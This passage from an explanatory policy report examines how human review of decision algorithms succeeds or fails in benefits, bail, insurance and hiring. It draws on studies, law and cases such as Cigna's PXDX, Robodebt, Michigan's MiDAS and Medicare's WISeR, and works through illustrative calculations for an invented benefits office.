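An office can let caseworkers override the algorithm freely or restrict overrides in several ways. None of the studies above randomly assigned people to different override rules, so the evidence for most rules is indirect.

| Rule | Relevant evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm, but the Allegheny workers resisted faulty scores | Bad overrides take effect as easily as good ones |
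| Written reasons | Kentucky's judges could satisfy the rule with a couple of words, but the factors that court officers noted in the mid-Atlantic city did predict misconduct | Staff learn which phrases nobody questions |
| Supervisor's approval | The Allegheny workers still resisted faulty scores when they needed approval | Staff stop asking, or the supervisor approves without reading |
| One direction only | Mainly arithmetic, as below | The algorithm's errors in the other direction stand |
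| Quota | Theory that sometimes favours a cap on exceptions | Staff may spend the quota on the wrong cases |
| Discretion earned by track record | The bail judges' skill lasted over time, but was hard to measure for any one judge | The office rewards luck |

The table below compares calculated results for some of these rules in the invented office. The calculations assume that errors are independent and that caseworkers accept advice at the same rates under every rule. They also assume that the supervisor is as accurate as an ordinary caseworker, judges each override afresh, and restores the algorithm's answer when disagreeing with the override. Some totals are off by one because of rounding.

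| Rule | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 64 | 30 | 94 |
| Free override | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Caseworkers may only change "refuse" to "pay" | 18 | 52 | 70 |
| Caseworkers may only change "pay" to "refuse" | 113 | 11 | 123 |
| Supervisor must agree to any override | 27 | 19 | 47 |

The direction of an override matters so much because most claimants are eligible. A caseworker who wants to pay a claim that the algorithm would refuse is right about two times in three, while one who wants to refuse a claim that the algorithm would pay is right less than three times in ten. The result would be the opposite in an office where most applicants were ineligible.

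Allowing only overrides that lead to payment also saves work, because caseworkers need to review only the 234 claims that the algorithm refuses. If a wrongful refusal is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful grant, this rule does less harm than requiring a supervisor's approval. In the bail version, judges may release defendants against the algorithm's advice but may not detain them against it. The court could then see how every override turned out, because each one would release a defendant.

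Requiring a supervisor's approval is similar to a tie-break, and the result depends just as heavily on the second person. If supervisors sided with the algorithm as often as the tie-breakers in the earlier research did, the office would make about 84 errors instead of 47. Supervisors may also approve mostly one kind of override. In the mid-Atlantic city, court officers could recommend an override to the judge if a supervisor approved. Officers recommended one in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. The study measured how well the judges decided but did not measure whether these recommendations were right.

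Written reasons are more useful if the office asks for a fact instead of an opinion. An auditor can check "Employer confirmed 12 hours a week" but not "seems genuine". The office can then look for facts that keep appearing in correct overrides and add them to the algorithm, as Angelova and colleagues suggest for the information that skilled judges use.

A cap on overrides forces caseworkers to choose which ones matter most. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Frankel showing that a firm sometimes does best to cap the number of exceptions each manager can make. But a cap helps little unless people know which of their overrides are good. If caseworkers in the office gave up half of their overrides at random, errors would fall only from 100 to about 97. A cap can also be unfair to claimants, because someone who applies late in the month may meet a caseworker who has no overrides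 left.

In the bail study, judges who performed well tended to keep performing well, which seems to favor giving more discretion to people with good records. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, they found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for chance. But they say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to rate each one reliably.

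A benefits office would face the same difficulty. A caseworker who handles 1,000 claims a year makes about 136 overrides. If the office audited all of them, it could estimate the share of correct overrides to within about 8 percentage points. If it audited one in ten, the margin would be about 26 points, which is too wide to tell a good caseworker from a bad one.

The gain from exempting the best people may also be small. The average results for the two groups of bail judges imply that the weaker group decided roughly 78% of the cases. Making every judge follow the algorithm would cut misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, and making only the weaker group follow it would cut misconduct by about 2.7 points. The second figure is probably too high, because the researchers sorted the judges using the same cases they used to measure performance. Most of the improvement comes from restricting the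 weaker judges, so a court that can't tell the groups apart loses little by restricting everyone.

An office that restricts overrides still needs protection against faults like the one in Allegheny County. It could let any caseworker report a suspected fault and hold the affected claims until someone has checked the software. Repeated attempts to override the algorithm on similar claims would be another warning, so the system should record blocked attempts as well as allowed ones.

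## What a human reviewer needs in order to catch errors

Permission to override an algorithm is of little use to a caseworker who can't tell when the algorithm is wrong. To catch errors, a caseworker needs time, facts that the algorithm lacks, authority to change the result, freedom from punishment for doing so, practice deciding claims without the algorithm, and feedback on past decisions. An office can check its own records for signs that one of these is missing.

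| Condition | How its absence shows |
|---|---|
| Time | Reviews last seconds, and difficult claims take no longer than easy ones |
| Facts the algorithm lacks | Caseworkers' notes repeat the form, and overrides are wrong about as often as right |
| Authority | Refusal letters go out before the review ends, or managers reverse most overrides |
| No penalty | Overrides drop after a reprimand, or in the last days before a monthly target falls due |
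| Unaided practice | Caseworkers make more errors than they used to when the algorithm is switched off |
| Feedback | Caseworkers can't say how many of their overrides were right, and the confident ones do no better than the rest |

### Time

Suppose a manager in the invented benefits office asks one caseworker to check 500 of the algorithm's decisions in an eight-hour day. Even with no breaks, that allows 57.6 seconds for each. A full review takes 30 minutes, so the caseworker could complete only 16.

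At its usual error rate, the algorithm makes about 47 mistakes in 500 claims. A random sample of 16 claims would include one or two of them, while 16 drawn from the claims it refused would include about four, because 27% of its refusals are wrong. If the caseworker checked all 117 refusals and nothing else, they would have about four minutes for each, enough to read the form but probably not to reach an employer by phone. Fully reviewing all the refusals in a day would take more than seven caseworkers.

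The American health insurer Cigna is an example of review with almost no time. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PXDX, which checks whether the test or procedure on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

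Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the company used the system for quick denials, and two Cigna members later sued over it in California, as The Hospitalist reports.

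Cost may explain why the doctors had so little time. According to the documents, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014. It estimated that this would add 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that price, Cigna would have lost money by reviewing these claims properly and refusing them.

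An agency should make the same calculation before it promises that a person will review every refusal. If a proper review costs more than the claim is worth, the agency can either pay the claim or openly automate the refusal and accept the legal duties that follow. Paying someone to sign refusals without reading them protects claimants no more than full automation does.

### Facts that the algorithm lacks

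More time doesn't help if the reviewer has nothing new to look at. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil and chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or another person. Sele and Chugunova had selected the estimates so that both sources had the same average error, and told participants so.

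For 108 participants, the estimate they received became their final answer. The other 184 could change it as much as they liked, and everyone earned more for accurate answers. Being able to change the estimate increased how often participants chose the algorithm, from 66% to 73% of the time.

But their changes made the answers slightly worse. Final answers were off by 18.0 percentiles on average when people could adjust them and by 17.4 when they could not. Participants also intervened less on the worst estimates. They changed 60% of the estimates that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of the others, and they moved the ones they changed by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the others.

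Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed as an "emergency brake", which may be a little harsh. The model and the participants saw the same nine facts, so the model's worst errors were probably about pupils who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested. Participants could not have identified those pupils from the profiles. They were like a caseworker who checks an algorithm by rereading the form it used. A caseworker who phones the employer could learn something new and do better. The experiment is therefore better evidence about review without new information than about review in general.

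Policymakers often try to help reviewers with explanations of how the algorithm works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviews experiments in which such explanations did not help people use predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. Facts about the case look more useful. Agarwal and colleagues found that patients' histories helped the radiologists they tested.

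### Authority and the cost of using it

*Human review*, an audit toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and adequate training, and to make sure they are independent and can influence senior managers. In 2019 the ICO also said that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report (2019).

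Reviewers can be penalized without being reprimanded. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. In the invented office, a caseworker must check 500 decisions a day, and reviewing one properly takes the time allotted for 31. If the manager counts only finished claims, agreeing with the algorithm is always the safest choice.

An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows how a reviewer's own interests can conflict with the purpose of the review. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed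 addition or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

One group of professionals decided alone. A second received advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both attributes. The researchers told the second group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate.

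The warning did not prevent discrimination. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, those advised by the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those advised by the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality. Neither AI had much influence on any single choice. Even when its grades for two applicants were far apart, people picked the one it graded higher only about 55% of the time. That was still enough to change which applicants did well overall.

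Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time, so they risked losing money if they rejected its advice to be fair. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen interviews are too few to generalize to a profession, but an employer who wants reviewers to stop discrimination should say so in writing and stop rewarding them only for speed or profit.

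### Practice and feedback

Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade now has some support from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies. The centres then randomly assigned patients to colonoscopies with or without AI, as Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. Because the doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided, the researchers could compare these with the ones done before the centres introduced AI.

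Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A comparison of two periods can't prove that AI caused the decline, because the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The study ran for only about six months, which seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they expected the software to help, and that could be easier to reverse. There is also evidence against a loss of skill. *Long-term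 learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a later study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal".

A benefits office can check whether caseworkers' skills are declining by hiding the algorithm's answer on a random sample of claims, which also keeps caseworkers in practice. The office would need to audit about 740 unclear claims decided without the algorithm in each period it compares to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the error rate on such claims from 19% to 25%. A small office might take years to collect that many, so it would have to schedule regular practice without waiting for proof that skills have declined.

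Without feedback, reviewers may not notice that they need practice. Nobody in Sele and Chugunova's experiment learned whether an answer was right. Participants who could change the estimates gave less accurate answers than those who could not, but rated their confidence higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they could not judge their own decisions or the AI's without learning how they turned out.

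### Who takes the blame

Green argues that poor human review can be worse than no review. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some let a person depart from the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none of these defines the word precisely.

His argument has two parts. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, because they accept bad advice, reject good advice and give extra weight to whatever the algorithm measures. Second, the promise of human oversight makes a doubtful algorithm look safe enough to adopt, so the agency never has to settle whether it should use the algorithm.

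Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentences unless it changes some of them. He argues that if the court did not trust the score to change a sentence, it should have kept the score out of sentencing.

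Oversight also determines who gets blamed. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more careful, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

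Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in the investigators' position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

In Albright's account of Kentucky, blame shifted away from judges because they could point to the legislature's public recommendation. By contrast, an agency that calls its algorithm only a "second opinion", as Austria's employment service did, leaves the caseworker responsible for every result.

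The evidence for the first part of Green's argument is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that child-protection workers in Allegheny County resisted many faulty scores. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people also did better with an AI than without one, so an agency that would otherwise have no algorithm may gain from adding one as an adviser, even if its staff are poor at correcting it.

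Green would still have people take part in these decisions, but he proposes that an agency should first have to show, in writing and with evidence, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works. The public would review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm until the report was approved.

The invented office shows how such a requirement might work. When caseworkers can override the algorithm freely, they make slightly more errors than it does alone, so the office could not claim that its reviewers catch more errors than they add. If caseworkers may only change "refuse" to "pay", total errors fall well below the algorithm's, and the office could justify keeping them if a trial confirmed the calculation. Both arrangements would satisfy a requirement to have "a human in the loop".

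Proof of this kind is expensive, and an agency could face a higher standard for a new algorithm than for the unaided decisions it replaces, even though those decisions may be worse. Green would limit the requirement to high-stakes uses. He also warns that successful oversight can't justify an algorithm whose purpose is unjust, and might make such an algorithm harder to oppose.

### European Union law

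Most current legal rules require a person to be involved in a decision, and some also specify the conditions under which that person must work. A rule could instead require evidence that the person's review is effective.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Green objects that the rule, read literally, stops applying as soon as anyone is nominally involved. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2018 by advising that oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

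The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores and banks decided on loans, so the agency could say it made no decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by selling a prediction and leaving the final step to someone else.

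That test is based on how much the score influences the result, which is closer to actual practice than whether a person signed. But it doesn't measure whether the person makes fewer errors. A bank clerk who overturned scores at random would draw on them less strongly and make worse decisions.

Agreement rates have a similar weakness. The ICO said in 2019, when Britain still followed Article 22, that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had properly assessed its output. The second condition is essential because even a perfect reviewer in the invented office, who corrected all 94 of the algorithm's errors, would agree with it on 906 of 1,000 claims. A regulator who looked only at agreement would push caseworkers to override correct answers.

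Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

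None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, as White & Case report in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new law postpones the rules for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, until 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, Lewis Silkin (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

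Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. These include some of the uses where a false match would do the most harm.

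"Separately" is the most important word in that rule. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second checker sees the first one's signature and goes along with it, the figure stays at 20%. Requiring two approvals also increases wrongful rejections. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, two checkers working separately will reject 19% between them.

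Article 14 specifies what reviewers must be able to do, but a provider can comply without showing that reviewers catch errors. Technical standards could still add such a test. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, says one purpose of the delay was to get those standards in place before enforcement starts.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law no longer generally forbids significant decisions of this kind, but organisations that make them must provide safeguards.

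The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide to the new rules, describes what meaningful involvement requires. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when it can still change
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take the relevant facts into account.

This must happen for every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record what the person did. The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the ICO expected to publish the final version that summer.

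Under this test, the invented office could not call a decision human just because a caseworker looked at one claim in 20. If the algorithm decided the 700 clear claims, the office would have to treat those decisions as automated and provide the safeguards. It would face tighter limits if the algorithm used health information, as it probably would for a disability benefit. But it would have less reason to employ a token reviewer, because it could lawfully automate many decisions without one.

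The draft covers authority and training well, but its criteria don't mention a minimum time for review, unaided practice or feedback. They describe what a reviewer should do without specifying how many errors the reviewer should catch. An organisation could therefore keep perfect records of its reviews even if they didn't improve its decisions.

According to A&O Shearman, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. The ICO also notes that human involvement can vary within a single recruitment round. A hiring manager may consider a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but reject another with one click because of a low score, so low-scoring candidates, who most need a careful review, are the least likely to get one.

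### State laws on insurance denials

Some American states instead require human involvement specifically when care is refused. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

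Requiring human review only for refusals saves work, as does the invented office's rule that caseworkers can only change "refuse" to "pay". But the law has to define what counts as a review. ProPublica reports that Cigna's doctors were signing medical denials in batches at a time when many states already required a doctor to review them. Maryland's insurance regulator said doctors who only rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with that state's rules.

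Arizona's wording is stronger than a bare requirement for a doctor's signature because it would rule out signing 50 unopened files at once. But it sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could still give its doctors a minute per file and a monthly scorecard. Neither state's law covers the earlier step in which software selects requests for closer scrutiny.

California comes closest to a rule about performance, because insurers there must periodically review their software's performance and results. The law doesn't require the same check on the doctors who use the software. A regulator could add one by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of each insurer's denials without seeing the original decision. An insurer whose doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim would then have to explain the share of denials that the independent doctors overturned.

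## Notice, appeal and correction for the person affected

A claimant whose wrongful refusal gets past every reviewer can still appeal. An appeal is another stage of the decision structure, with its own errors, and it starts only if the claimant acts. The share of wrongful refusals it corrects is

share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed.

When the algorithm decides alone in the invented benefits office, it wrongly refuses 64 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the office corrects about 5 refusals and 59 eligible people still go without the money. If all those appeals succeeded, the office would correct only one more. If twice as many people appealed and 80% still won, it would correct five more, so a clearer refusal letter could help more people than a better appeal panel.

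The office could instead have caseworkers review all 234 refusals before they take effect. This is the same as the earlier rule of paying when either approves. If errors are independent, it prevents most wrongful refusals but adds 34 wrongful grants. Appeals also lead to some wrongful grants. The table assumes that 5% of the 170 rightly refused people appeal and that 20% of those win.

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Claims that staff read |
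|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, no appeals | 64 | 30 | 0 |
| Appeals at the rates above | 59 | 32 | 15 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 54 | 33 | 30 |
| Caseworkers review every refusal first | 6 | 64 | 234 |

At the first set of rates, reviewing every refusal does less harm than relying on appeals, unless a wrongful grant is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. This comparison leaves out the cost of the reviews.

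The office would overturn about 7 of its 15 appeals, although 27% of all its refusals were wrong. The success rate of appeals depends on who appeals as well as on how good the first decisions were, so a manager who relied on it might conclude that nearly half of all refusals were wrong.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an agency acted on an estimate and left the people affected to disprove it. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme tried to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* says the Department of Human Services divided each person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with those reports.

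Averaging works only for people who earn about the same all year. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a Conversation article by an expert who reported to the commission, points out that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Their yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation counts $1,000 of income in each fortnight when they had none. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, they appear to owe $6,500.

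A mismatch like this can be a good reason to investigate. An officer who obtained the payslips would have seen that the job ended before the claim began, and closed the file. Robodebt removed that check. The department automatically raised a debt when the figures disagreed, and the recipient had to show that the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

The burden of proof can change who is charged even when the calculation flags the same people. Suppose averaging flags 100 people, of whom 40 were overpaid and 60 were not, and payslips survive for half of each group. If the department has to prove each debt from payslips, it recovers money from 20 people, misses 20 and charges nobody wrongly. If the recipients have to disprove the debts, it charges all 40 who were overpaid and 30 who owe nothing but have no payslips.

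The commission also found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. But it was the new procedure that turned a false match into a debt, when previously it would mostly have wasted an officer's time. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission as saying that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

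The government had several chances to stop the Robodebt scheme. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that in November 2014, before the scheme began, a second department received legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that this department passed the advice on to Human Services at the time. Recipients later appealed and won, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly rejected the use of averaging. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but Human Services kept using the same calculation for everyone else.

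By the end of 2016 the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, an Australian financial regulator. The government kept the scheme going until November 2019. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, while Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices.

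### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had committed fraud. Many people never had a real chance to contest the decision. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency let MiDAS issue fraud findings automatically. The agency sent notices to beneficiaries' online accounts, and some people never saw them, the Associated Press (2017) reports. Someone who has found a job has little reason to keep logging in to an unemployment account. People who did not know about the accusation could not answer it, so the finding stood and the time to appeal ran out. The state auditor later found that in 2014 the agency had failed to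 give proper notice, which prevented timely appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also said the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people.

Appeals worked well for people who managed to file them. Open Minds reports that the finding of fraud was upheld in only 8% of appeals. This success rate did not help people who never saw the notice, because the first factor in the appeal formula was zero for them.

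Poor software started the problem, and because fraud findings were automatic, no member of staff had to notice it. The failed notices left many people unable to correct it. Restoring human review would protect future claimants but would not help those MiDAS had already accused. The agency put staff back in charge of fraud findings in August 2015, but it was not until January 2017 that a federal judge, with the agreement of both sides, ordered it to stop collecting money on the earlier findings. Collection could resume only after staff had reviewed the individual case, confirmed the finding and sent a new notice.

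*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, a May 2017 statement by Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, says the agency was reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. Open Minds calls the 92% of appeals that did not uphold fraud an "error rate", but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 47.5% is not the software's error rate either, because the agency was judging its own past decisions and staff may have taken part in some of them.

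### A hearing before the money stops

The US Supreme Court had set a standard for cases like these long before MiDAS. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it considered New York City's practice of stopping welfare payments first and holding a full hearing afterwards. It ruled that the constitutional guarantee of due process requires the hearing to come first, because an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting.

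Recipients must receive timely notice with reasons, and be able to appear in person, present evidence and question opposing witnesses. They may bring a lawyer. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the original decision, and must explain the result using the evidence from the hearing. The ruling in effect makes payment the default while the dispute is open, so the state will pay some ineligible people for longer.

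Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court let the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed three factors: what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far additional procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government. An agency that audits its refusals can measure the second factor instead of guessing. *Goldberg* concerned people already receiving welfare, so it doesn't directly settle what an office owes a new claimant.

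Questioning witnesses is harder when the evidence is a score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem with a right to explanation, which covers most of the Act's listed high-risk systems. A person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if an organisation based the decision on the system's output and it has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's main rules for these systems do not apply yet, so it is unclear how useful the right is to claimants for now.

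The right applies after the decision, to people who ask, and does not entitle them to a new decision, though Article 22 of the GDPR separately lets people contest some fully automated decisions. How much the right helps with an appeal depends on what the explanation contains. "Your score was below the threshold" gives a claimant nothing to answer, but a claimant who reads "we calculated your income from 40 hours of work a week" can send in payslips showing 12. The second explanation could raise both factors in the appeal formula, because the claimant can see that the office made a mistake and knows how to prove it.

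### Few people appeal Medicare Advantage denials

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. Many receive it through private insurers, in plans called Medicare Advantage, which require approval in advance for some treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of government data by a health policy organisation, gives these figures:

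| Medicare Advantage in 2024 | |
|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that overturned the denial, fully or partly | 80.7% |

Appeals overturned about 9% of denials (the product of the last two figures), or roughly 380,000. Another 3.6 million denials were not appealed. The share appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019 but is still low.

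The 80.7% overturn rate covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't show how many of the others were wrong. If all the unappealed denials were right, insurers made mistakes in at most 9% of denials. If they would have been overturned at the same rate, about 2.9 million more patients would have won an appeal. The truth is probably somewhere between, and only an audit of unappealed denials could narrow the range. KFF points out that an overturned denial was not necessarily a mistake, because the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. Whether or not the denial was a mistake, the patient may have waited longer for care.

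Appeal rates and outcomes also vary widely between insurers. Patients or their doctors appealed 1.6% of denials by Kaiser Foundation Health Plan and 19.9% of those by CVS Health. Appeals succeeded 51.0% of the time at Kaiser and 95.5% at Centene. Centene also denied 12.3% of requests, the second-highest share among the large insurers, so its high rate of successful appeals is more worrying than a high rate at an insurer that seldom denies requests.

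In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, few services needed advance approval. In 2022, doctors and patients appealed 6.4% of denied requests and won 28.7% of those appeals, so appeals overturned less than 2% of denials.

### WISeR

Since January 2026, traditional Medicare has required more approvals in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot covers more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections for back pain. Six private contractors review the requests with the help of AI.

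According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, a doctor may ask for approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and submit a claim that the contractor reviews before Medicare pays (*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). Medicare's regular claims processors still issue the payment or denial, but they have to follow the contractor's decision.

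WISeR did not change what Medicare covers, but GAO concluded that the notice creating it was a rule that the government should have submitted to Congress, because a new decision-maker with new technology and a different form of pay could change the outcome of claims. Medicare pays its regular processors for the cost of their reviews, while it pays WISeR contractors a share of the spending they prevent.

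The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, lists several protections in CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*:

- A suitably licensed clinician must review every denial.
- Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician.
- A contractor earns nothing for a refusal that a resubmission or an appeal overturns, and can earn only one payment per patient for a given service.
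- CMS audits decisions, and can cut a contractor's pay for inaccurate or late ones or remove it from the programme.

The loss of pay after a successful appeal is a weak deterrent if few people appeal. At the Medicare Advantage rates, a contractor would lose payment for about 9 denials in 100. Resubmissions could cost it more, since they are unlimited and it pays to process them, but this deterrent depends on doctors continuing to resubmit. The penalty for poor quality also looks small. EFF, a digital rights group that is suing CMS for records of the programme, found a reporting guide in which low quality scores reduce payments by 5% to 10%. A contractor could make up for a 10% cut by issuing 11% more denials that stand.

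Human review may have reversed more than half of the initial refusals in Texas. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) relays a Washington Post finding, cited in EFF's lawsuit, that 62% of requests there were approved initially and 84% after human review. The figures are third-hand, and they don't show whether reviewers corrected the software's mistakes or received missing documents.

Notices were a problem from the start. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, although it was supposed to decide within three days. Arizona's contractor had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, and Washington's had sent some blank or incomplete ones. The Arizona contractor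 said its problems were technical and did not affect its clinical reviews. But even if the review was good, a patient who receives no letter, or a blank one, has nothing to appeal.

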